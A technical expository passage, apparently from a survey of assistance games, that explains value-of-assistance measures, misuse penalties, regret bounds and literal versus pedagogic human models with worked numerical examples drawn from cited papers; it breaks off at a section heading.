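Helpfulness describes a whole plan, but an assistant that can intervene only once needs to know what a particular action will be worth before taking it. Roboticists call that action's worth the *value of assistance*.

Amuzig, Dovrat and Keren (2023), in *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents*, consider a wheeled robot that follows a planned path but becomes less and less sure where it is. The assistant is a drone that can fly over once, either to put the robot back on its path or to tell it its true location. If the drone intervenes at point τ on the path, the value of assistance is

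V(τ) = C(rest of the path without help) − C(rest of the path with help at τ)

where C is expected cost. Whatever happened before τ is the same in both cases and cancels out.

To estimate C, the assistant needs a map M of how costly each location x is and a probability distribution for the robot's position at each time t:

C = ∫ ∫ P(robot is at x at time t) M(x) dx dt

The distribution of the robot's position is a bell curve centred on the planned path, and it widens as the robot travels. If the drone puts the robot back on the path, the curve shrinks to a point and starts widening again. Help is most valuable just before a stretch where small errors have serious consequences, such as a narrow gap between obstacles, and adds little where the robot could wander without harm.

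Amuzig and colleagues compared these predictions with the average savings in three million simulated runs over 100 random maps, each with 15 places where the drone could put the robot back. The best place had the highest predicted value 60 per cent of the time and one of the three highest 92 per cent of the time. Predictions stayed close to the actual savings even when the assumed noise was wrong by up to 25 per cent.

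The team also drove a real robot along a six-metre path 155 times. Predicted savings fell within one standard deviation of the measured average in 3,999 of 4,000 cases. This supports the model of how this robot drifts, but the 4,000 cases are not separate tests, because the researchers produced them by laying 1,000 random cost maps over the same recorded drives at four waypoints.

In *Value of Assistance for Grasping*, the robot that needs help is an arm that has to pick up an object without knowing exactly how it is lying. Masarwy, Goshen and colleagues (2023), in *Value of Assistance for Grasping*, let an assistant look at the object from one of several positions and share what it sees. In simplified form, the value of looking from position x is

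VOA(x) = E[ γ(g′, p) − γ(g, p) ]

Here p is the object's true pose, and γ is the probability that a grasp succeeds on an object in that pose. The arm would choose grasp g without help and g′ after receiving the observation. The assistant doesn't know p, so for each possible pose it predicts what its sensor would show, how the arm would update its belief, and which grasp the arm would then choose. It then averages the change in the probability of success, weighting each pose by the probability it assigns to that pose.

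This calculation requires a model of the recipient as well as of the object, because the same image can help one arm and not another, depending on how each updates its belief. In laboratory tests with five objects, choosing the viewpoint with the highest predicted value raised the average probability of a successful grasp by about 0.2 when the arm received laser scans, under each of three update rules. With a depth camera, the gain was 0.08 under one rule, and there was no gain on any object under the other two. Those two rules compared silhouettes or outlines, so they had trouble distinguishing poses that looked alike and were sensitive to small distortions in the image. For a computer mouse, even good observations usually added almost nothing, because the arm's first choice of grasp was nearly always the best one already.

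In both papers, the assistant knows the goal but is uncertain about the physical world. Assistance games mostly deal with uncertainty about the goal, but the same method applies. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant samples possible intentions from its belief and simulates the user's answer to a question. It then compares the expected reward after the answer, minus a penalty for asking, with the expected reward of acting now. The office assistant that is unsure whether θ is 0 or 1 should be willing to ask if the penalty is at most 40, since the answer would add 40 to its expected reward.

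Chess offers a version with human recipients. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, asked which single move an assistant should make on a player's behalf. Their measure is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the player's expected result from position s if they carry on unaided, and Q(s, a) is the result if the assistant plays move a and the player then carries on as usual. A chess engine's favourite move assumes perfect play afterwards, which may leave an amateur in a position they can't handle. The researchers therefore learned both quantities from large collections of human games. In simulations with few interventions, this method beat the engine's recommendations at every skill level. In a study with 20 players and 600 games, it significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skill players, and for high-skill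 players it did about as well as engine moves.

These measures value one intervention at a time. *Joint Task Assistance Planning via Nested Branch and Bound (Extended Version)* (2026) points out this limitation for value of assistance. Two acts of help may not be worth the sum of their separate values. For example, telling a robot its location twice in ten seconds is barely more useful than telling it once. In chess, Δ assumes that the player gets no more help after the move, which becomes less accurate the more often the assistant steps in.

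### What the user makes of the help

The arm that gained nothing from the camera at least lost nothing. A person who misuses good advice can end up worse off than with no advice at all. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate the quality of the advice from the way a person uses it. Their setting is a decision, such as a diagnosis, that a person makes with some information of their own and a signal from an AI. Their Theorem 1 states that

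realized benefit = marginal value of the AI's signal − misuse penalty

The realized benefit is the drop in expected loss compared with the person deciding alone. The marginal value is the largest drop an ideal user could get by combining the signal with what the person already knows. The misuse penalty is the average distance between the ideal user's decision and the real user's, measured by the same loss function.

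The theorem holds for Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error and cross-entropy. For squared error, it holds because the ideal user has already extracted everything useful from the information, so the remaining error is uncorrelated with anything the user can see. Departing from the ideal decision therefore can't cancel any of that error on average, and it adds the square of the departure to the loss.

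Neither term on the right can be negative, because an ideal user could always ignore a useless signal. But their difference is negative whenever the penalty is the larger of the two. Amin and colleagues analyze this for *correlation neglect*, where people treat two sources as independent although both rely on the same evidence. A doctor might read an X-ray, see that the AI agrees, and become more confident without realizing that the AI looked at the same X-ray.

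Their formulas make it easy to put numbers on this. Suppose a doctor estimates some quantity with a mean squared error of 1 before seeing any evidence and 0.5 after using their own. The AI has half as much evidence as the doctor, and the doctor has already seen four fifths of it. An ideal user would bring the error down to 0.493, so the marginal value of the AI is 0.007. A doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion ends up with an error of 0.528. The misuse penalty is therefore 0.035, and the realized benefit is

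0.007 − 0.035 = −0.028

The AI's signal is accurate as far as it goes, and the doctor would still be better off without it.

In this model, even a weak AI always helps a user who neglects correlation if the overlap is less than one half. Above one half, the AI has to be strong enough to make up for the double counting. In the doctor's case, it would need 1.2 times as much evidence as the doctor has, and with that much evidence it would do better deciding alone.

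Low overlap can also make an AI far more valuable to a person than you would expect from its accuracy alone. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A positive result from either one means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If they use separate evidence and both give a positive result, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

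The baseline in Theorem 1 is a person who makes the best possible use of their own information, but real people often don't. Someone who misjudges the evidence when working alone has a higher loss than this baseline, so the AI may help them even when the formula gives a negative number. When Freedman and colleagues don't know how a person would work alone, they similarly assume that the person would use the best plan, and they call the resulting H a lower bound.

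### When is help guaranteed not to hurt?

In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) prove that an assistant never leaves the user worse off on average if it knows how the user will respond to its advice and can choose its advice accordingly. In their model, the user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway.

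They first show that suggesting the objectively best actions is not enough. In a small game, going left earns 0.5 and ends the game. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best policy is to go right twice. An inexperienced user would go left at first and, if they ever reached the second choice, would pick at random. Alone, they earn 0.5. With an assistant that always suggests going right, they earn

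(1 − α)/2 + α²

on average. If they accept a quarter of the suggestions, this is about 0.44, which is less than they would have earned without help. The first suggestion sometimes leads them to the dangerous choice, and they then usually ignore the second. The advice pays off only when α is above one half.

This happens because the user accepts some suggestions and ignores others within the same game. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) covers a user who follows either all the advice or none of it. For that user, the best policy for the task is also the best advice. In Dieckow and Murena's game, a user who followed all the advice in a quarter of games and played their own way in the rest would earn 0.625 on average, so the advice would help even though the acceptance rate is the same as before.

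Lemma 3.1 of the AAMAS paper covers an assistant that takes the user's behaviour into account when it plans its suggestions. In every state s,

V*(s) ≥ V_assisted(s) ≥ V_alone(s)

where V* is the value of perfect play. One way to see the second inequality is to imagine an assistant that always suggests the action that would be best if the user then carried on alone. If the user accepts, they do at least as well on average as with their own choice. If they refuse, nothing changes. The optimal assistant does at least as well as this one. In the small game, it would suggest going left whenever α is below one half, and the user would earn the same 0.5 as before.

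The guarantee requires the assistant to know the reward, the user's own policy and how likely the user is to accept each suggestion. It also requires that the advice not change the user's habits. Dieckow and Murena tested what happens when some of this knowledge is missing, using only simulated users, who had to cross a grid while certain landmarks attracted or repelled them. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. An assistant that learned about the user as it went along did as well as one with full knowledge when the acceptance rate was at most 30 per cent.

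A similar argument applies to assistance games, where the assistant doesn't know θ. Suppose the assistant can do nothing, and the human then behaves as they would alone. The assistant's best response then gives a J at least as high as the human would get alone, because doing nothing is one of the policies it could have chosen. But J is an average over all values of θ, so people with unusual wishes can still be worse off with the assistant than without it.

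### Better off than what?

The office assistant that watches the human gains 67.5 over the human working alone, but only 69 − 51.5 = 17.5 over the assistant that ignores the human and makes 50 of each item. The other 50 comes from having an extra worker, even one that pays no attention. The 67.5 figure is relevant to deciding whether to buy the assistant, but 17.5 is much more informative about how well it has understood what people want.

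The choice can determine whether a particular person counts as better off. The watching assistant makes 90 of one item, which is worth less than 50 to someone with θ between 4/9 and 5/9. These people, one in nine, would be better off with the assistant that ignored them, though they are all still far better off with the watching assistant than alone.

Researchers who study people working with AI face the same choice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which is about AI that helps people do harm, divides the joint performance of the human and AI by the performance of the human alone. To measure synergy, it instead divides by the performance of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. In the office game, the first ratio is 69/1.5 = 46 and the second is 69/50 = 1.38.

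*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. Alone, they got 55.5 per cent right. Working with GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone scored 71 per cent, so people would have gained more than 15 points just by copying its answers. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39 per cent alone. Copying its answers would have lowered people's scores by more than 16 points, but working with it raised them by 16. The gain over the human alone is larger for GPT-4o, but the Llama result is better evidence that people and models can do better together than either does alone.

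An average gain can also hide losses on particular questions. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to 1,621 people in an earlier experiment, where the AI gave a fixed recommendation with an explanation and people couldn't discuss it. On average, people with this advice did better than either people or the AI alone. But on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without the advice. A less accurate AI could easily have turned the average gain into a loss for the same users.

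The human-alone baseline can also change. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked facts, some with AI assistance. Between the first and third waves, the accuracy of unassisted raters rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent as they gained practice. Showing raters evidence without a verdict, which had been the most effective assistance earlier, no longer improved accuracy significantly. Also showing them the AI's judgments and its confidence in those judgments now made them less accurate than they were without help.

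## How far does an assistant fall short of the best possible help?

In the office game, the assistant that watches an expert gains 67.5 over the human working alone. We can't tell from that figure whether a better assistant could have gained 68 or 670. For that we need the assistant's *regret*, which is the most it could have achieved minus what it did achieve.

"The most it could have achieved" has two common meanings. *Oracle regret* is the reward lost compared with an assistant that knows θ from the start. *Assistance regret* is the reward lost compared with the best pair of human and assistant policies when the assistant must learn about θ from what the human does.

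An office assistant that knew θ would make 90 of the preferred item, except when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, where 50 of each is worth more. The human would have nothing to teach and could make two of their favourite. Together they would earn

1.5 + (1/9) × 50 + 2 × ∫ 90θ dθ ≈ 1.5 + 5.56 + 62.22 = 69.28

where the integral runs from 5/9 to 1. The expert and the assistant that watches them earn 69, so their oracle regret is about 0.28. The optimal joint policy loses only about 0.006. Nearly all of that is the cost of sending the message, because people in the middle band make one of each when they would slightly prefer two of the same. Compared with the best pair, the optimal joint policy has no regret at all, and the expert pair has a regret of 0.27.

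These figures are averages. The expert pair's loss of 0.28 comes entirely from the one person in nine whose θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and someone with θ just above ½ loses 5. Researchers therefore often also bound the *worst-case* regret, which is the largest loss for any θ.

The two benchmarks are nearly equal here, but they can differ widely. Suppose an assistant can bring coffee, tea or cocoa, and the person must signal by ringing a bell once or twice. Over 100 mornings, the person wants coffee 50 times, tea 30 times and cocoa 20 times, and each correct drink earns 1. An assistant that knew θ would earn 100. With the bell, the two can earn at most 80, by using one ring for coffee and two for tea. If they earned 70, their oracle regret would be 30, but they could have avoided only 10 of it.

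Oracle regret is popular partly because its benchmark is easier to compute. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, once both players know θ they can act as a "hive mind", and the game becomes an ordinary MDP with a single decision-maker. (Some researchers instead hold the human's policy fixed and give θ only to the assistant. In the office game, the answer is the same.)

An assistant's error rate is a poor substitute for either kind of regret. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers assistants that pick one goal at each step and act as if it were certainly right. Their expected oracle regret per step lies between the error rate times the smallest loss a mistake can cause and the error rate times the largest. If each mistake causes a loss of between 1 and 10, an assistant that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has an expected loss of between 0.05 and 0.5 per step. Two assistants with that error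 rate can therefore differ up to tenfold in how much they lose.

### Counting rejected offers

Fern and colleagues bound oracle regret without solving the whole game by restricting their hidden-goal model to what they call a *helper-action MDP*. At each step, the assistant offers to help with one action, for example by opening a door or showing a shortcut to a folder. If the action suits the human's goal, the human takes it and earns a bonus of 1. If it doesn't, the human takes another suitable action, as they would have done alone, and there is no penalty.

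The human would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal, so the oracle regret of any other assistant is the number of offers the human rejects.

Fern and colleagues analyse a very simple rule. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the human has done so far. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that the offer would suit, then makes the offer with the highest total. The rule doesn't look ahead, and it's cruder than Bayes' rule because it removes goals from the list but never changes the relative weights of those that remain.

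Suppose the assistant offers help with action h, and the human rejects it and takes action a. The goals left on the list are those that a suits but h does not, because the human would have accepted h if it suited their goal. Let q be the total prior probability of these goals, and let p be that of the previously listed goals that h suits. The two groups don't overlap, so p + q is at most the old list's total. The assistant preferred h to a, so p is at least q. Therefore q is at most half of the old total, and every rejection at least halves the probability left on the list.

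After n rejections, at most 2⁻ⁿ is left. The true goal g is always on the list, so its prior probability P(g) can't be more than 2⁻ⁿ, which means that

n ≤ log₂(1/P(g))

Averaging over the goals gives Theorem 3:

expected rejections ≤ Σ P(g) log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. It doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the bound on rejections is the same for ten steps as for ten thousand.

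### Eight folders

If a person is equally likely to want any of eight folders, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The assistant gets at most three rejections on average, and in this case the same limit holds whichever folder the person wants.

Now suppose the person wants one folder half of the time, another a quarter of the time, and so on, halving until the last two folders each have probability 1/128. The entropy falls to 1.98, so the assistant can expect fewer than two rejections. But for someone who wants one of the two rarest folders, the guarantee is now only that there will be at most seven rejections. A prior that fits people's habits improves the average bound but weakens the guarantee for anyone with an unusual goal.

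No rule can do much better than this in every case. The proof of Theorem 4 places the goals at the bottom of a tree with two branches at every fork. With eight folders, the tree has three levels. Each branch is equally likely to be the right one, so any assistant has a 50 per cent chance of a rejection at each level and an expected total of 1.5 rejections. In general, the expected number of rejections in such a tree is at least half the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. Fern and colleagues left open how to close the gap between this lower bound and the upper bound.

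The arrangement of the goals matters as well as their number. If the eight folders are side by side, a person who rejects a wrong offer then opens the right folder, which leaves nothing to guess. When the world is deterministic and only one action suits each goal at each point, the smallest number of rejections that any assistant can guarantee equals the *tree rank*. The end points of the tree have rank 0. Every other point has the highest rank among its branches, plus one if two or more branches tie for the highest. The three-level tree has rank 3, and the side-by-side folders have rank 1.

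What if the assistant's prior is wrong? If the true distribution is P and the assistant uses Q, Theorem 5 adds a penalty to the bound:

expected rejections ≤ entropy of P + Σ P(g) log₂(P(g)/Q(g))

The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q equals P. If the assistant assumes the skewed prior above and the person actually wants all eight folders equally often, the bound rises from 3 to about 4.4.

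A skewed prior can lead to more rejected offers. Suppose the folders are nested, so that at each level the person either opens a folder or goes one level deeper, and the prior favors the folders near the top. The assistant may then offer to open the folder at every level and get 3.5 rejections on average. If it had treated all the folders as equally likely, it would have kept offering to go deeper and got at most one rejection. A designer who doesn't know people's habits can always assume equal probabilities, because the number of rejections then never exceeds the logarithm of the number of goals (Theorem 6).

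That logarithm can be large. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ Minecraft house plans were equally likely, it would be about 1,329, which is more than the plot's 1,100 cells.

The simple rule is easy to follow, but finding the best possible rule is hard. Even in the helper-action model, deciding whether an assistant can reach a given reward is PSPACE-complete when the world is random. If only one action suits each goal in each state, the simple rule is already optimal on average, and in a deterministic world a fast algorithm can also minimize the worst case. If a goal can have several suitable actions, minimizing the worst case becomes NP-complete, even when the number of suitable actions is fixed. The difficulty is that an assistant can infer little about a person's goal from an action that suits many goals.

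### What the bound assumes about people

The entropy bound assumes that the human is competent alone, recognizes good help, and is never hurt by a bad offer. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), who introduced these theorems in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, acknowledge that the results cover only unobtrusive help for a competent person.

The true goal stays on the assistant's list as long as the user acts competently. If the user clicks on the wrong folder by accident, the assistant permanently crosses off the right one, and the halving argument no longer applies. People who are still learning what they want cause deeper problems, since they may not have a settled goal to keep on the list. The systems that Fern and colleagues built use a full Bayesian update with a model of the user instead of the list, so a stray click lowers a goal's probability without eliminating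 it, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

The assumption that people recognize good help is doubtful when help is hard to check. A programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite that would improve the code, because reading it would take too long. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that a user accepts a proposal as

σ( κ [ΔV − ρ g(d)] )

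Here ΔV is how much the user would gain, and d is how much the proposal differs from the current version. The effort of checking it is ρ g(d), and κ controls how decisively the user responds. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is ½ when the gain equals the effort.

In this model, the user may reject a proposal because it is bad or only because it is too much to read, so the assistant can't safely rule out a goal after a rejection. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one the user will probably reject. In the example they plot, acceptance and rejection are equally likely at a distance of 2, but the most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts only about 17 per cent of the time. In their simulations, an assistant that planned for what it would learn from each response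 did better than short-sighted ones when checking was the main obstacle, so counting its rejections would be the wrong way to score it.

People also accept bad help. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal they had written. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, including one that cited a theory with invented references. Students who only chose which suggestions to take adopted 81 per cent of the sound ones and 65 per cent of the flawed ones. When students had to justify each choice in writing, they adopted 86 and 41 per cent. Because the researchers planted the flaws, the results don't measure how often AI suggestions are flawed in ordinary use. But they show that acceptance is weak evidence of good help, and in the helper-action model only acceptance earns reward.

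An assistant's offer of help can waste people's time even when they correctly ignore it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption during bug fixing, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work.

If each rejected offer carries a fixed penalty c, the assistant falls 1 + c behind the oracle with each rejection, and the theorem's bound becomes (1 + c) times the entropy. However, the assistant may no longer be worth having. In the three-level folder tree, the person accepts 1.5 offers and rejects 1.5 on average, so with c = 1 they do no better than they would alone. The helper-action model doesn't let the assistant stay silent, because the assistant has no reason to when bad offers carry no penalty.

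### Regret over many rounds

The entropy bound covers one episode with one goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues consider a human and an assistant who interact for T rounds. In each round, the human sees that round's θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, then responds. Both then see the reward, which is between 0 and 1, but only the human can work out what reward a different response would have produced.

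Their definition of assistance regret is

R(T) = max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(what the players did in round t)

The maximum is over fixed pairs of policies, where πᴴ maps each θ to a human action and πᴿ maps each human action to a response from the assistant. "In hindsight" means choosing the pair after seeing all T preferences. In the bell example, the best fixed pair earns 80.

If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give two pairs of learning algorithms, one with regret that grows like T^(3/4) and the other with regret that grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and √T is 100, or averages of 0.1 and 0.01 per round.

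In both versions, the human's algorithm works out a good pair of policies, plays the human's half and changes the pair only rarely. In the slower version, the assistant runs a separate learner for each human action and finds its new responses by trial and error after every change. In the faster version, the human uses a sequence of actions to tell the assistant its new policy, in a code the two agreed on before the first round. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. It is not known whether players can reach this rate without a code.

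The guarantees are weaker than they look from the rates alone. The slower bound also contains a factor that depends on the number of actions, and with ten actions for each player this factor is 100. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound is then larger than the total reward available until T passes a hundred million, so it guarantees nothing before that point. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think this factor may be larger than necessary. A more basic limitation is that the human has to run an algorithm too, so the theorem doesn't cover a person who simply acts on their wishes. The assistant's algorithm uses only its own actions and the rewards it sees.

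### Why 63 per cent?

Both guarantees compare the players with 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair earns. In the bell example, this would be just under 51 of the 80. That game is small enough that the players could find the best pair by checking all 72 pairs of policies. But the number of pairs grows exponentially with the size of the game, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction in every game unless RP = NP.

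The proof uses the maximum coverage problem. The human has k signals that don't affect the reward, and each assistant action satisfies some set of preferences. The assistant can assign one action to each signal, and the human then sends a signal whose action gives them something they want. Choosing the best pair of strategies for the human and assistant therefore means choosing k sets that together cover as many preferences as possible.

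A natural method is to pick k sets one at a time, each time choosing the set that adds the most preferences to those already covered. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current coverage and the best possible. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best possible coverage. This fraction rises towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as k grows, so the method always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. The computer scientist Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a better fraction is NP-hard. An efficient learning algorithm that beat 63 per cent could solve Feige's hard cases with the help of random choices. RP, a class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve, would then equal NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

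Faster planning methods don't remove this barrier. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the planner can use the shortcut from the cooking game, filling in the human's best action directly, without losing optimality. But the planner still has to search through the assistant's plans, which is the hard part in a coverage game.

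### When preferences react to past play

The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play starts. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that without this condition, the players can lose a constant amount per round forever.

Suppose an adversary chooses which drink the person wants each morning, knowing everything the two players have done so far. If requests for coffee and tea would each succeed more than half of the time, each drink must have its own ring pattern that the assistant usually answers correctly. That leaves no pattern for cocoa, so a request for it would succeed at most half of the time, and the adversary picks cocoa. At least one drink always has a success rate of half or less, so the players expect to earn at most ½ per round. In hindsight, however, the least-wanted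 drink came up at most a third of the time, so a fixed pair of strategies that ignored it would have earned at least ⅔ per round. The regret over T rounds is therefore at least T/6. With more human actions (and at least one more preference than actions), the lower bound rises towards T/2.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers every way a person's wishes could change in response to what they were given before. Real people do change what they want in this way, but not to defeat the assistant, and ordinary changes of taste may be much easier to handle.

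This measure of regret can also mislead when the assistant's actions change the person's preferences. Suppose an assistant brings crisps every day until the person craves them. Bringing crisps was the best policy for the preferences that actually occurred, so the regret may be close to zero. Fruit might have led to different cravings and a higher total reward, but the regret calculation holds the cravings fixed. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that this kind of regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the player.

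Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* as a replacement. It compares a learner's reward with the reward it would have received by following another course from the start, including how the environment would have reacted. They proved that no algorithm whose only feedback is its own rewards can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, if the environment can react to the entire past. Such algorithms do exist if the environment reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds. These results are for a single learner, which doesn't also have to agree with a partner on what signals mean.

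## What if the human acts in order to influence the assistant?

Most of the guarantees so far treat a person's actions as evidence of what they want. But someone who knows that an assistant is learning from them can choose their actions to inform or mislead it. A cook may take the extra time to lay out every ingredient before starting so that a kitchen robot can infer which dish is coming. An office worker who shares a thermostat may mislead the machine by setting the temperature higher than they like, so that it settles on a compromise closer to their taste.

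Teaching the assistant makes sense when it shares the person's aims, as it does in every assistance game described so far. The person has a reason to mislead the assistant mainly when it also serves someone else.

### From acting alone to expecting a lesson

A *literal* human acts as if no assistant were watching, while a *pedagogic* human acts to teach the assistant. A *literal assistant* expects a literal human, and a *pragmatic assistant* expects a pedagogic one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define these four players in sequence, each building on the previous one, in their Tetris example. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds a third before the assistant adds the last. The target is either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a wider shape, which needs both at the side. Each correct block earns +1 and each wrong one −1.

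The chain starts with the literal human, who picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q is the reward the human would get by taking that action and then carrying on alone, and β measures how reliably they choose well. This model of a noisy human is called *Boltzmann-rational*. When β is 0, the human picks at random. When β is very large, they take only the best actions and choose evenly among any that tie, which is why someone who wants an L puts the block at the side half the time.

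The literal assistant uses this model to update its belief by Bayes' rule, and favours replies with a high expected reward. The pedagogic human expects a literal assistant. For each possible move, they predict what the assistant would conclude and how it would reply, then rate the move by the joint reward that would result. The chain ends with the pragmatic assistant, which expects a pedagogic human and updates its belief accordingly.

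### The limit of a literal reading

Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and the literal assistant initially gives that shape a probability of b. The human's most telling move is to put the block at the side. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief in the wide shape becomes

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b/(1 + b)

This is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes the human never makes a mistake. When b is 0.25, the upper bound is the 0.4 calculated earlier, so the assistant still expects an L and completes one by putting its block on top.

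Putting the block on top would not help the human either, because the assistant would then rule out the wide shape, add a block at the side and again complete an L. Whenever b is below one third, the ceiling is below one half, so a human who wants the wide shape gets an L whatever they do.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also give a general version for two goals. If k actions are equally good for the true goal and m for its rival, and every good action for the true goal is also good for the rival, the belief can't exceed

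mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

When both goals have the same number of good actions (k = m), the assistant learns nothing from the human's action. The more good actions the rival goal has, the less likely a human pursuing it would be to choose one that also suits the true goal. If the rival goal has ten good actions and the true goal has one, the assistant's belief in the true goal would rise from a prior of 0.25 to 0.77.

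### How teaching removes the limit

The pedagogic human distinguishes between the two moves towards an L because the literal assistant may react differently to them. Suppose the assistant is somewhat noisy (with its own β at 1) and b is 0.25. It replies to a block at the side with another at the side 40 per cent of the time, and to a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. The expected rewards for the pair are as follows.

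| The human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| an L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants an L now has a reason to put the block on top, since this gives the assistant less chance to make a mistake. Someone who wants the wide shape still puts it at the side. A pragmatic assistant can work this out, so if it sees a block at the side, it becomes certain that the human wants the wide shape, even if it initially considered this very unlikely. It then puts its own block at the side, and the human gets the right shape.

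The human's moves carry information here only because the literal assistant's replies are noisy. If the pedagogic human expected the assistant always to give its best reply, both moves would earn 0 for someone who wanted the wide shape and 2 for someone who wanted an L, so the human would have no reason to prefer either move. A small chance of a different reply breaks the tie, but the smaller that chance, the more reliably the human must choose the better move for the signal to stay clear.

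### When is one round of teaching enough?

In principle, the chain could continue with a human who anticipates the pragmatic assistant, an assistant who anticipates that human, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it can stop at the pragmatic assistant if the game meets two conditions at the current state and belief. The pedagogic human's best moves for one goal must not be best moves for any other. Teaching must also not reduce the pair's reward, meaning that after any of these moves, the right reply gives them as much reward as if both had known the goal from the start.

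The proof is short. With no overlap, the pragmatic assistant can infer the goal exactly from the human's first move. Because that move loses no reward, the pair then gets the highest reward possible for that goal, as it would if the assistant had known θ from the start. Since this holds for every goal, no other pair of policies can do better, and neither player can gain by changing policy. A program can check both conditions by running through every combination of goal, human action and assistant action, which takes far less computation than solving a POMDP.

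Few of the games in earlier sections would meet this condition. The person with the bell may want any of three drinks but has only two signals, so some drinks must share a signal. In the office game, θ can take infinitely many values, but the human has only three moves. A human there with θ = 0.49 also gives up 0.02 in reward to teach by making one of each. No single block can identify one of 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the cases where a move only narrows down the possible goals. In their tests, they computed what simulated players would believe and used no human participants.

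### What if the human isn't teaching?

A pragmatic assistant draws strong conclusions, which is a problem if its assumption about the human is wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely and then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot concludes that there is a two-thirds chance that the grass is off limits. A pragmatic robot is certain of it, even though a literal human might have taken the pavement anyway.

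A literal robot makes the opposite mistake with a pedagogic human, because it learns less than it could. Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never the worse of the two. Let U be the payoff to the pair, with the human named first. In any game where both players receive the same payoff,

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

Each step follows from a definition. The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal one can't help. With a literal assistant, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human, because pedagogic behaviour is defined as an improvement on literal behaviour. The literal assistant is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help either.

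The payoffs in the Tetris game, with b at 0.25 and players who make no random errors, fit this ranking:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.5 | 2 |

The 1.25 arises because half of the literal humans who want an L put their block at the side, and the pragmatic assistant then confidently completes the wrong shape.

Despite the ranking, a designer may do better with the pragmatic assistant. In this table, it earns more on average if over a third of people teach. But the threshold depends heavily on the prior. If only one person in a hundred wants the wide shape, the literal assistant earns 1.98 with either kind of human, while the pragmatic one earns 2 with a pedagogic human and 1.01 with a literal one. About 98 per cent of people would then have to teach for the pragmatic assistant to earn more on average.

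### Testing the two readings on people

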